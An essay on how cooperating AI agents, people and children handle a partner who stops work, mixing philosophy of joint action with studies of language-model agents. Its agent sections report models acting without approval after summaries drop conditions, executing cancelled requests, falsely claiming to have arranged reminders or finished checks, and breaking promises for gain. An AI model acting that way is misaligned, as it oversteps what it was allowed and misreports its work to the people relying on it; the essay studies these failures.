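# Commitment and persistence among cooperating AI agents after a partner defects or withdraws

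## What happens to a joint goal when one partner stops

A joint goal is a goal that two or more agents pursue together, each counting on the others to do their part. If a partner falls silent, breaks down, announces that it is quitting, or leaves for something better, those who remain must choose whether to carry on, try to bring the partner back, or treat the arrangement as over. Philosophers of action, developmental psychologists, computer scientists who design teams of programs, and game theorists have each studied part of this choice. It now comes up in practice because developers set AI agents to work in pairs and groups.

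Suppose agents A and B agree to ship a software change. A will migrate the database, moving the stored records into a new layout, and B will update the client, the program customers use to read those records. Each version of the client can read only the matching layout, so neither agent's work is useful without the other's. When A has moved the customer records but not yet the orders, B stops answering.

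*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of this situation. It gave two coding agents one feature each to build in the same codebase, in separate workspaces, with a channel for messages. Pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In one failed run, an agent asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?", got no reply, and both continued with assumptions that might not fit together. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, so the ways the pairs failed are more useful here than the rates.

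### What makes the goal joint, and what a commitment adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. The same people could make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance, but only then would they be doing something together. Likewise, if A and B worked for different customers and A had merely noticed that B's update would make its own migration useful, B's stopping would only be bad luck for A. In the running example, A and B have a joint commitment because they agreed. Philosophers dispute what a joint commitment consists of, including whether it brings an obligation to the partner.

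A commitment differs from a prediction. Suppose A expects B to finish a job because B finished its last fifty. If B doesn't finish, A's forecast was wrong, but the forecast alone gives A no complaint against B. A does seem to have a complaint if B undertook to finish the job. The distinction is not always this clear. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a person can intend that "we" do something as long as he can reasonably predict that the others will play their parts, much as he can plan an afternoon on the beach if he can reasonably predict sun. One worry is that someone who treats a partner like the weather isn't really acting with that partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the matter open, since predicting what a person will do doesn't make the person's act any less voluntary.

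A commitment also differs from a preference, because it is supposed to hold even when B would now rather do something else. B may have preferred the client work at nine o'clock and some other job by noon. If B's promise lasted only as long as that preference, it would have been no use to A.

### Why B might have stopped

Suppose A told B that the customer records were ready and B could go ahead, but the message got lost and B is still waiting. B still shares A's goal, and to B, A seems to be the one who has gone quiet. A should resend the message, because almost anything else it could do would be worse.

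If B crashed, it hasn't given anything up either, but messages won't reach it. Someone has to find out how much B had already changed in the client, then restart B or replace it with another agent.

B may instead have stopped because it found the task impossible. The client depends on a component that cannot read the new layout, and nobody can replace that component in time. Persistence is the wrong policy here, and A should stop migrating and move the customer records back. B's mistake was not telling A, which kept working toward a goal that could not be reached.

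In another version, B tells A that its operator has reassigned it and that the half-finished client is in a shared folder. A knows why B stopped, but still has to settle who will finish the client. It is also an open question whether giving notice was enough to free B from the agreement.

Finally, B may have dropped the client for a customer who pays more, knowing that A relied on it. A reminder does little, because B already knows what it would say. If A holds B's place open, B can leave and come back without losing anything.

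All five cases are departures, meaning that a partner has stopped doing its part, whatever the cause. The missed message and the crash are only departures. The impossible task, the announced exit and the better offer are also withdrawals, in which the partner gives up the joint goal, with or without saying so. Only the better offer is clearly a defection, in which the partner knowingly breaks the commitment for its own gain. The announced exit could be one too, if B left for the money and notice alone didn't end the agreement.

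A can't tell four of these five cases apart, because in each it gets no answer. The remedy still depends on which case it is, and experimental evidence supports this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied groups of language models in which helping a partner had no downside for the helper and the instructions told every model to cooperate. Some groups still did badly, so the study automated one side of the exchange at a time, either the requests for information or the answers to them. Several weak performers did nearly perfectly once the answers were automated, but gained nothing from automated requests. They could do the task, but had not been helping their partners. Explicit instructions improved the models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for sharing improved the ones that lacked cooperation.

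Real agents also stop for reasons that fit none of the five versions well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle. A partner like that hasn't crashed or defected, and it may report the client as finished.

### Continuing, re-engaging and releasing

A can continue doing its own part and perhaps take over B's. If B crashed and A can write the client, continuing may be enough. If the task is impossible, A will later have to undo every further record it moves. If B took a better offer, continuing exposes A to exploitation, because A does the work of two and B may still share in the result. If B was only waiting for a message, A's takeover can produce two clients that don't fit together. Khatua and colleagues found this kind of duplicated work among their failed runs, where both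 agents built the same function and overwrote each other's details.

Re-engagement means trying to bring the departed partner back with a repeated message, a restart or a better arrangement. It takes little effort if B merely missed something. If B has crashed, A waits on a dead process while the database stays in two layouts and neither client can read all of it. If B has defected, repeated requests may just show how much A will tolerate. Slow reactions are also risky. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other do the cooperating. As the delay between messages grew, the agents began to exploit slower responses, though nobody had instructed them to. At very long delays, these cycles of exploitation decreased and mutual cooperation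 recovered, so the harm doesn't simply grow with the wait.

The remaining response is release, in which someone entitled to end a commitment does so before it is fulfilled. Computer scientists call the party who owes something the debtor and the party it is owed to the creditor. In the example each agent is both, because B owes A the client and A owes B the migration. A can tell B that it need not finish the client, but that doesn't mean A can excuse itself from the migration. If A just stops work, that is a second departure, not a release. The user who asked for the change may also have a claim on both of them.

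Releasing B is the wrong response when B was only slow. B comes back with a working client and finds that A has given the job to someone else or moved the records back. Even when A is right to release B, it can do damage by stopping work immediately, because a half-finished migration leaves customers worse off than no migration at all. A may still have an hour of cleanup to do after it has rightly given up the goal.

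### What a language-model agent remembers of an agreement

So far A and B could have been people. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to choose actions, use tools and exchange messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes delegating tasks to other agents among an agent's possible actions.

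Such an agent can forget an agreement without deciding to break it. At each step the program sends the model the text of the work so far, but the model can take in only a limited amount, called its context window. As the text nears that limit, the program replaces it with a summary or a selection, which is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything left out no longer reaches the model. Even more is lost when a new session starts, because each one "begins with no memory of what came before", according to Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat.

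Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran frontier models on programming and research tasks long enough to need repeated compaction. The goal and the progress mostly survived, because the agent could reread its own files. Rules that existed only in the conversation were lost more often. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

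In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the condition. Across their wider tests, mostly with open-weight models (which anyone can download), summaries kept only 17% of such conditions.

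Neither paper tested promises between agents, but the same problem could arise between A and B. A's migration scripts are saved on disk, but its promise not to touch the orders until B confirms that the client can read them may exist only in their messages. If a compaction drops that promise, A could move on to the orders, still pursuing the goal but unaware of the condition. When Wang and colleagues kept the conditions in a separate list and attached it to every summary, more than 90% survived, which suggests that agents should record their agreements where summarization cannot alter them.

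An agent may also promise something that it could never have done. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied requests such as "remind me tomorrow" put to assistants that run only when a user writes to them. When given no tools and no description of how they would run, four small open-weight models promised later action that nothing would carry out, or claimed to have already arranged it, in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%, though it also served as the judge. If B says "I'll finish the client tonight" but nothing will start B tonight, B was already certain to drop out when it made the promise.

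### What A ought to do, what is efficient, and what agents do

"What should A do about B?" combines three questions that need different evidence. What A ought to do depends on what it owes B and the user. Which option is most efficient depends on how likely each is to succeed, what time and resources it uses, and whether those are counted for A alone, for the pair, or for the user. Experiments are needed to find out what current agents do.

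What is efficient for the user, what an agent may do to its partner, and what an agent would actually do can differ in a single case. Suppose A's partner B needs another hour to write the client, while a new agent could write it in ten minutes. Replacing B is efficient for the user, but saving fifty minutes doesn't settle whether A may do it without telling B, which is still spending effort on a job it believes it has. A real agent in A's place might instead start writing the client itself without telling anyone.

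Test results are easy to misread as evidence of defection. Khatua and colleagues scored each run by whether the combined code passed the tests for both features, which measures how well the pair worked together, not whether one agent wronged the other. They read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% to agents not doing what they had promised, 42% to agents that had heard their partner's plan but proceeded as if the partner weren't carrying it out, and 26% to poor communication. Even the broken promises may not be defections. In their main example, an agent promised a particular check and later reported it complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Nothing in the example suggests that the agent gained by leaving it out.

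*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) bears more directly on the better offer. It had nine frontier models announce their moves publicly and then play games with fully stated payoffs, and found, in the words of its subtitle, that they "easily break public promises for self-interest". Each game was played only once, so a model could not lose anything in a later round by breaking a promise. The finding is evidence of how models behave under those incentives. It doesn't establish that breaking a promise is permissible, or that it is efficient for agents that will need each other again.

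Persistence is just as hard to interpret. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had an assistant promise a team member that it would do something once a condition was met. In some runs, the same person then cancelled the request. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, carried out the cancelled promise in 69% of those runs. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then act a few turns later when the condition was met. If A ran on that model and B asked it to call off the migration, A might well agree and then move the orders anyway.

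## What partners owe each other, according to philosophers of joint action

Whether A has grounds to complain when B stops answering depends on what they came to owe each other by agreeing to ship the change, and philosophers of joint action disagree about that. Some hold that people who act together always owe it to each other to carry on, and that none of them may leave early unless the others agree. Others hold that people can act together without owing each other anything, although in practice they usually do owe something.

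### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert, in *Walking Together* (1990), asks what turns two people walking side by side into two people out for a walk together. People out for a walk together, she argues, are entitled to rebuke each other for drifting off, and they know it. Wanting to walk next to each other isn't enough, because Jack and Sue could both want this while each suspects that the other would rather be alone. If their wishes are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows, and so on, then Jack has a good reason to keep pace, because he wants Sue's company. But Sue still isn't entitled to rebuke him if he drifts ahead. Announcing their goals wouldn't change this, because an announcement only lets each predict what the other will do.

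Neither Jack nor Sue has shown the other that they are ready to take up the goal together. It would be enough for Jack to ask whether he may join Sue and for her to say that she'd like the company. Gilbert calls the result a joint commitment. Programs that coordinate through status updates could also lack one. If A posts that it is migrating the database and B posts that it is updating the client, each can plan around the other, but on Gilbert's view neither owes the other anything yet. They would have obligations to each other if A proposed that they ship the change together and B accepted.

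In *Joint Commitment* (2015), Gilbert compares joint commitment with a decision that someone makes alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at one café, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. This is a mistake only because she hasn't changed her mind, which she was free to do at any time. But unless partners in a joint commitment have some special understanding, they can rescind the commitment (cancel it before fulfilling it) only together.

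In her 2021 lecture *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert describes José, who is walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stops. Marta has the standing, by which Gilbert means the authority, to rebuke him and demand that he start walking again. A bystander who sees the same thing doesn't obviously have that authority. For Gilbert, "José owes it to Marta to keep walking" and "Marta has a right to it" are just other ways of describing Marta's authority. Marta has it because she and José together made the commitment that settled how both of them ought to act.

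José might instead announce that he is going home. Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert generalizes this point in her concurrence condition, which says that no partner can drop out without fault unless the others agree or the partners have a special understanding. So when B tells A that its operator has reassigned it, the message alone isn't enough, because A hasn't agreed to B's leaving.

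Incapacity is a somewhat special case, because someone who cannot go on will usually just say so, and the partner will usually accept it. Gilbert adds that the claim tends to work whether or not the speaker is honest. If B reports that the client is impossible to write, A may therefore accept the report even if it is dishonest.

### What a breach does to the commitment

Suppose B takes the better-paid job without asking anyone. On Gilbert's account, B violates the joint commitment but doesn't end it. She says that partners who stop pursuing the goal without the others' agreement fail to fulfil "a standing joint commitment". She also says that each partner's individual commitment lasts exactly as long as the joint one, so B's defection doesn't automatically free A.

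It is less clear whether A may now end the commitment. Gilbert holds that every party must take part in rescinding it. If B has announced that it is leaving, A could treat the announcement as B's part in the rescission and complete it by agreeing. A could treat an open defection the same way, since B has shown that it wants to leave. This doesn't apply to a crash or a lost message, because B has expressed nothing. These are inferences from Gilbert's rule. She doesn't say in the lecture whether a breach lets the wronged partner end the commitment alone, and in *Joint Commitment* she notes that rescission has special features when there are only two parties.

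A may not need that power in order to stop work. Gilbert allows that a partner can be justified, all things considered, in not doing its part even though nobody has rescinded the commitment. If B discovers that the migration is exposing customers' records, B should stop at once, whatever A says, even though it still owes A its part of the work.

Tossut, in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, argues that Gilbert cannot explain why it would be rational to ask for permission to leave, or to grant it, because her account eliminates individual preferences. Gilbert later suggested bringing personal preferences back in, but Tossut argues that this doesn't solve the problem. The objection seems weaker when B wants to stop because the task is impossible, since the joint goal then gives B a reason to ask. It is stronger when B has a better offer, since B's only reason to ask is then a personal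 preference. Even there, Gilbert could perhaps say that a preference is a good enough reason to ask for permission but not to leave without it.

### Bratman's shared intention

Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), starts from one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month has to get a ticket at some point, can't also buy one to Paris for the same days, and shouldn't keep reconsidering the trip unless he learns something new. He can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Bratman claims that ordinary plans like these, suitably connected, are enough for two people to act together.

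Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they make the trip together, and that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of a car. Bratman calls such intentions interlocking. Each also intends that their subplans mesh, so that both can be carried out, and that each respond to what the other does. Other things equal, each person's intention will persist if and only if the other's does. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

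A's design for the new layout and B's design for reading it are subplans. They mesh if B's client can read what A produces. In Khatua and colleagues' coding test, the agents that ignored their partner's plan lacked the responsiveness Bratman describes.

None of Bratman's conditions mentions an obligation. If one traveller knows that the other needs help with the luggage and doesn't give it, she undermines something she intends, and Bratman calls that irrational. Whether she has also wronged her companion is a separate question, as he thinks a string quartet shows. The cellist keeps in time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece together, and we can explain why the quartet stays in time without considering what the players owe each other.

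Gilbert has replied to Bratman that this leaves the arrangement unstable, because a person can drop a personal intention whenever she likes. If B finds a better job, it can drop its intention to finish the client, and A's intention is then set to lapse too. Bratman's partial answer is that the partners can trust each other "to some extent", because each may know that the trip is no fun alone, that neither can manage it without the other, or that they have exchanged promises. A and B do need each other, but that gives B a reason to stay only as long as B wants the change to ship. Once a better offer has changed what B wants, only something like a promise would still bind it to the work.

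### How an assurance creates an obligation

Bratman agrees that partners often have moral obligations to each other, arising from sources such as assurances and deliberately induced reliance. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained how assurances could create such obligations in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose B deliberately leads A to expect that B will finish the client unless A agrees otherwise. B knows that A wants to be sure of this and acts to provide that assurance, and both of them know all of this. Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, B must then finish the client unless A consents to B not finishing it or B has some special justification. The idea is that people have good reason to want assurances they can rely on, and an assurance that the giver could cancel just by giving a warning would be worth much less.

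Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. Someone who has led another person to expect something, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss that the expectation would cause. A timely warning can be enough.

What B owes depends on what B did at the start. If B told A to count on it for the client, B needs A's consent to stop. If B only let A see that it was working on the client, and could tell that A would migrate the records as a result, B may leave as long as it warns A before the records move. If half of them have already moved, a warning is too late to prevent the loss, and B would have to do something more, such as helping A move them back.

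Gilbert, by contrast, holds that B owes A its part as soon as the joint commitment exists, even if A doesn't rely on B or want an assurance from it.

### Searle's we-intentions and Tuomela's we-mode

John Searle, in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), argued that acting together involves a "we-intention", an attitude that cannot be broken down into intentions of the form "I will do this" plus beliefs about other people. Because the attitude exists in each individual's mind, Searle accepted that a person could have it while being wrong about whether the others were taking part, or whether they existed at all. A could therefore go on we-intending to ship the change after B had gone, and would just be mistaken about B. Searle's account describes A's state of mind well enough, but it doesn't settle what B owes or when A should stop. Gilbert and Bratman both require an actual tie between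 the partners.

In *The Philosophy of Sociality* (2007), Raimo Tuomela distinguished pursuing a goal as a private person, which he called the I-mode, from pursuing it as a member of a group, the we-mode. Two people in the I-mode can want the same thing and even help each other get it. In the we-mode they act for the group's reasons, the goal counts as achieved for one of them only if it is achieved for all, and they are collectively committed to it. An agent in the I-mode takes whichever of the client job and the better offer pays more, while an agent in the we-mode asks what the group should do, which B's higher pay elsewhere doesn't settle by itself. Gilbert wrote that Tuomela's work from the 1980s didn't treat obligations as built into joint activity in the way she does.

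### Coercion, bad goals and partners who may leave at will

Bratman disputes the view that partners always owe each other something. He asks what moral norm could give A a claim on B when A forced or deceived B into taking part, or when the two are engaged in torture. Among AI agents, A would be forcing B if it locked B out of B's files until B agreed to write the client.

Gilbert accepts the consequence. In her view, a joint commitment obligates the parties because they made it jointly, regardless of how they came to make it or for what purpose. A reviewer of her 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation* calls this perhaps her most startling claim. She defends it by arguing that these obligations are not moral ones. Saying that B owes A the client means that A has the authority to demand it, even though A should not do so and B may be morally required to refuse. In *Walking Together*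 she supports this distinction by pointing out that people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for a walk together, and would still know that they could rebuke each other.

This reply avoids the absurd result that torturers have a moral duty to finish the job. It also makes the obligation less useful to an agent deciding what to do, because B can owe A the client even when B should ignore that obligation. Bratman holds that anyone who claims partners owe each other something has to defend the norm behind the claim, and that norms of rational planning won't provide one.

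It is easier to settle what partners owe each other when they have said that either may leave at will. Gilbert describes Patty, who runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks along with him for as long as it suits them both. When she says "I'm stopping here", Fred has no grounds for complaint, because they both understood the walk as one she was free to leave. Similarly, if agents A and B state at the outset that either may leave when its operator reassigns it, B doesn't need A's agreement to go when that happens. Scanlon's weaker duty might still require B to warn A if A stood to lose something.

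Bratman imagines two people who have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, and who each insist that they have no obligations to each other. He thinks they could still play together in a quartet. Under Gilbert's test in *Walking Together*, however, their denial would cast doubt on whether they are doing something together at all. Bratman and Gilbert disagree partly because Gilbert wants to capture what people mean when they say they are doing something together, while Bratman wants conditions that are sufficient to explain how people coordinate.

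Gilbert and Bratman disagree more sharply about insincere partners. Gilbert imagines that Marta and José agree to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to stop halfway. Gilbert says that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman would say that they have no shared intention, since neither intends that they get there, though the agreement may still give each a ground for criticism. A similar disagreement arises when agent B promises A that it will finish the client tonight, but nothing will start B tonight. If B's "yes" counts as expressing readiness, Gilbert would hold that A can complain as soon as the work fails to appear. On Bratman's conditions, A and B probably never shared an intention, even though B said it would do the work.

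### Whether people think that leaving takes permission

Gilbert's argument rests on what people ordinarily take themselves to owe each other, so researchers can test it by asking them. In *Why We Need a New Normativism About Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) gave 214 American adults one of four versions of a short story in which two people are walking and one suddenly leaves. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, to what extent the two had been acting together and whether the one who left had to seek permission. The table gives the median answers.

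| What the story showed | Acting together | Had to seek permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of walking together | 1 | 0 |
| Slight signs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Walking, chatting and laughing together | 4 | 1 |
| An exchange of promises | 4 | 3 |

If Gilbert is right, the permission ratings should rise as soon as people see the pair as acting together, but they hardly did. Only the promises raised them significantly, and only compared with the first two versions. The difference between the promising pair and the chatting pair narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), so the study doesn't firmly separate the effect of promising from that of obviously being together.

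In a second study, 192 adults read the version with slight signs. Some were asked whether the person leaving should notify the other, some whether that person needed the other's permission, and one group was asked both. The median answer was 5 out of 6 for notice and 1 for permission. People who considered permission first rated togetherness at a median of 2, compared with 4 in every other group, which probably explains the low rating of 2.5 in the first study. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together brings a duty to give notice, and that a duty to seek permission comes from promising.

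These results call for caution, partly because one question asked whether the person *should* notify and the other whether the person *has to* seek permission, which sounds more demanding. Gilbert doesn't require an explicit request either, and the researchers acknowledge that telling a partner you're leaving can come close to asking. People may also assume that anyone can leave a casual walk, like Patty's walk with Fred, in which case the low ratings fit Gilbert's own exception. Even when the partners exchanged promises, the median rating only reached the middle of the scale.

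The preference for notice is a problem for Bratman as well. According to Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, he has held that the walking case involves no obligations, because nobody relies on anybody or gives an assurance. Yet survey participants who saw only slight signs of togetherness rated the duty to notify at 5 out of 6. He could attribute this to the general pressure to be courteous, which he mentions, and the survey can't rule that out. The result also matters less for his account, since he isn't trying to capture everyday judgments.

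Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, criticized Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's conclusions. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) replied that he had misinterpreted both the debate and their paper, and ran new experiments to address his criticisms. In *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship* (2024), they found that people judged partners to have obligations to each other even when their joint action was immoral, which fits Gilbert's claim that the obligations don't depend on the goal. When the partners were friends, people saw them as more together but didn't change their judgments about what the partners owed each other.

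A and B are closer to the promising pair than to the strollers, because they explicitly agreed. They also have more to lose, since a half-finished migration is worse than one never started. Nobody in these stories abandons a job like that, so the ratings are little evidence of how people would judge B for leaving partway through.

### What A should do, and whether A and B can be programs

Gilbert suggests that Marta might begin by asking José whether anything is wrong and, if something is, help him to continue. Likewise, when B goes silent, A should ask what has happened, help if it can, and demand the client from B only if that fails. Young children also protest when a partner stops, so such demands are not just a philosopher's idea. If B wants to leave, A can agree, and they then end the commitment together. If B has crashed and cannot agree, A may have to stop work without ending the commitment,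 and rely on being justified in doing so.

On Bratman's account, A should find out whether B still intends to ship the change. If B only missed a message, the shared intention is intact, and A has the same reason to help B as the traveller has to help with the luggage. If B has given up the goal, A's intention will lapse too, other things equal. A then has to check what assurances it has given and received, including any it gave the user. It may owe the user a working database even though it no longer shares an intention with B.

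Neither account includes a rule for how long A should wait, or for what A should do after discovering that the goal is impossible. Computer scientists have written explicit conditions for dropping a joint goal.

Neither account requires feelings. Bratman defines intentions by their functions, such as leading an agent to find ways to carry them out and ruling out conflicting plans, and he allows that different psychological mechanisms could serve those functions. A program could plausibly qualify if its plans actually constrained what it did next. Many language-model agents would have trouble keeping their plans as stable as he requires. He says that not every agent with goals is a planning agent, and an agent seems a poor candidate if it loses its plan when a summary replaces its context, or reopens the plan with every new message.

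Gilbert describes a joint commitment as an exercise of two or more wills, though it creates no new centre of consciousness, and the parties have to understand what they are creating. It isn't clear whether a language model has a will in this sense. Engineers can still copy her rule against unilateral cancellation by storing the agreement where neither agent can delete it alone. Two programs can also read their plan from the same file, which people can't do with their intentions. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) describes a view on which two people share one intention as literally as siblings share a parent. A shared file is only a record until it guides what both agents do, so having one isn't enough to share an intention in this sense.

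Rebukes may not influence software as easily as they influence people. Gilbert mentions several reasons why people keep even agreements they should never have made, including wanting to avoid a rebuke and not wanting to let the others down. An agent that doesn't mind being rebuked would lack the first motive. On her account it would owe its partner just as much, but its designers would have to find another way to get it to do its part.

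## How children and apes respond when a partner stops

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar surveyed adults, who have had years to learn what other people expect of them. With an 18-month-old, who is too young to answer questions about whether a partner may leave, an adult can instead start a game, stop in the middle and watch what the child does.

Ross and Lollis used this interruption method in 1987 with children aged 9 to 18 months. An adult played a simple game with the child, such as taking turns to beat a drum, and stopped at a moment chosen beforehand. From about 13 months, children tended to vocalize more when the adult stopped, and they sometimes took the adult's turn. Ross and Lollis concluded that the children understood the game as cooperative, with a role for each player. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, thought this conclusion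 was premature. A child might make a noise just because a familiar game has gone wrong, and might take the adult's turn to copy the adult or to play alone.

### Thirty-two children and three chimpanzees

Warneken and colleagues designed four tasks that were new to the children and required two people to act at the same time. In one, a toy sat inside a cylinder that moved up and down. One player had to push the cylinder up and hold it there while the other reached in from the far side, and transparent screens prevented one person from doing both. In another, the toy was in a 110-centimetre tube that opened only if two players pulled the handles at its ends. The other two tasks were games with no toy to win. In the first game, one player slid a block down one of two sloping tubes for the other to catch in a tin can. In the second, both players held the rim of a small trampoline and bounced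 a block on it.

The adult played properly for two rounds. In the third and fourth rounds he waited until the child had joined in, then stopped for 15 seconds. He might let the cylinder drop, or let go of the trampoline and put his hands on the floor. He kept looking at the child but didn't respond to anything she did. After the 15 seconds, he resumed his part.

Sixteen children aged 18 months and sixteen aged 24 months each went through about eight interruptions. The team gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by humans, with food in place of the toys and a familiar caretaker as the partner. The researchers classified each interruption by what the child or chimpanzee did for most of it. The table gives the percentage of interruptions in each category, averaged across individuals.

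| Main behaviour during the interruption | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, or played at something else | 23 | 17 | 33 |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29 | 22 | 54 |
| Waited, ready to go on | 26 | 22 | 13 |
| Tried to re-engage the partner | 22 | 38 | 0 |

The best-known result of this experiment, that every child tried at least once to re-engage the adult, comes from a separate and more inclusive count. For this count, Warneken and colleagues went through the recordings second by second, looking for any gesture, push or word that directed the adult to the apparatus. All 32 children gestured to him at least once, and children of both ages communicated with him in a little over 60% of interruptions. The two-year-olds used words in half of their interruptions, saying things like "Man!" or "Lift it", while the 18-month-olds used them in about a fifth.

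On the stricter measure in the table, 23 of the 32 children spent most of at least one interruption trying to get the adult back. The rise from 22% to 38% between the two ages wasn't statistically significant. The children didn't always call the adult back. They often waited for him, and about as often tried to manage alone.

In 22 interruptions, the researchers identified no attempt by the chimpanzees to get the caretaker to resume. All three had retrieved food with her help, and two of them reliably opened the tube with her. When she stopped, they usually gave up or tried to get the food by themselves. They knew how to ask a human for something. In another study, the same three had handed over containers they couldn't open, or taken the human's hand.

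Warneken and colleagues inferred that the children had formed a joint goal with the adult, while the chimpanzees had been pursuing goals of their own. The inference about the chimpanzees rests on only three animals. Even if a third of young chimpanzees would try to re-engage a human, a random sample of three would include none of them about 30% of the time. None of the three would play the trampoline game, so the researchers couldn't test how they responded when it was interrupted. The researchers also couldn't reliably tell where the chimpanzees were looking, and acknowledge that they may have missed signals made by gaze.

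The children's age and their partner also matter. In a 2007 study, Warneken and Tomasello found a weaker version of the children's pattern at 14 months. When Brownell and Carriger paired toddlers with each other in the early 1990s, children younger than 30 months almost never responded to a disruption with a gesture or a command. An adult who has just played two perfect rounds is more predictable than another toddler, and children may have more reason to call the adult back.

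### Does the child want a partner or a tool?

A toddler who waves at an adult partner who has stopped may not have a joint goal with the adult. She may just want the toy and be trying to restart the part of the apparatus that lifts the cylinder, much as agent A would restart a database server that stopped responding. Warneken and colleagues called this explanation of the toddler's behavior the "social tool" interpretation and admitted in 2006 that they couldn't fully rule it out.

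After getting a toy out, 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put it back in the apparatus, which is some evidence that they wanted more than the toy. But a child who enjoys the game has her own reason to want it to continue, and she may need the adult for that too.

Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, designed two experiments to address the dispute, one with 24 children of 27 months and one with 24 children of 21 months. They kept the lift and the sloping tubes, for which the child needed the adult, and added two games that she could play alone. In one, the players said a rhyme and then each pressed a lever to make a rabbit appear. In the other, each ran a toy train up a ramp and let it roll down. A child who regards her partner as a tool should try harder to get the partner back when the task needs two people than when she could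 play alone.

The researchers also varied whether the adult stopped because she was unable to go on or because she was unwilling. In the train game, she either knocked her train onto the floor and said "Oh, whoops!" or put it there on purpose and said "Well, no". In the rabbit game, she needed a sponge to press her lever. Either a second experimenter took the sponge away while the adult was looking at her watch, or the adult moved it to the same place herself. In both versions, she then did nothing for 10 seconds with the older children or 15 with the younger ones.

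At 27 months, children encouraged the adult by word or gesture in 39% of interruptions when she was unable to continue and 26% when she was unwilling. At 21 months, the figures were 33% and 19%. Whether the child needed her made almost no difference. The older children encouraged her in 34% of interruptions when they needed her and 31% when they didn't, and the younger children did so in 27% either way.

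Taken alone, the first result is compatible with a clever child who treats her partner as a tool. Handing a train back to someone who has dropped it will probably restart the game, and handing it to someone who has just put it down on purpose probably won't. Warneken and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that such a child would still have no reason to bother when she can play alone. Their case therefore depends on the second result, that they found no difference between the two kinds of task. With 24 children in each experiment and standard errors of 5 to 7 percentage points, they could easily have missed a modest difference. A child might also want company in the rabbit game without believing that she and her partner have a joint goal.

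The first result is also somewhat uncertain at 21 months. For that age group, the researchers used a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. The main comparison would have missed the usual threshold for significance on the two-sided test they used for the older children. Still, 13 of the younger children encouraged the unable adult more often and 4 encouraged her less often, which is close to the split among the older children.

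The researchers counted offering the adult an object as one form of encouragement, so a toddler who likes picking up things that people drop would score as trying to restore a joint activity. Warneken and colleagues reply that the cues varied a lot between tasks. In the lift task, the adult either tried and failed to do her part or just played with the apparatus. In the rabbit game, the sponge ended up in the same place no matter who had moved it. A single superficial cue is therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern, though a general readiness to help people in difficulty might.

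Protest makes more sense if the child sees the adult as a partner, because there is little point in scolding a tool. Six of the 27-month-olds protested at least once, always at an adult who was unwilling to continue. Only one 21-month-old protested, and only once. The researchers expected few protests, since small children seldom scold an adult they hardly know. They ask readers to treat the pattern with caution.

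The adult's reason for stopping did not affect what children did with the apparatus. They carried on with their own part or both parts in about 43% of interruptions, and waited in about 40%. Toddlers therefore seem to treat their partner differently depending on why the partner stopped, but the reason does not seem to affect whether they keep going themselves.

### Apes that try to restart a game

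Later evidence has weakened the claim that apes never try to re-engage a partner. By 2012, Warneken and colleagues themselves cited studies in which some nonhuman primates, in some situations, prompted a human or another animal to resume. The older literature also describes one male chimpanzee who, after much training, sometimes took his partner by the arm and led her to the apparatus.

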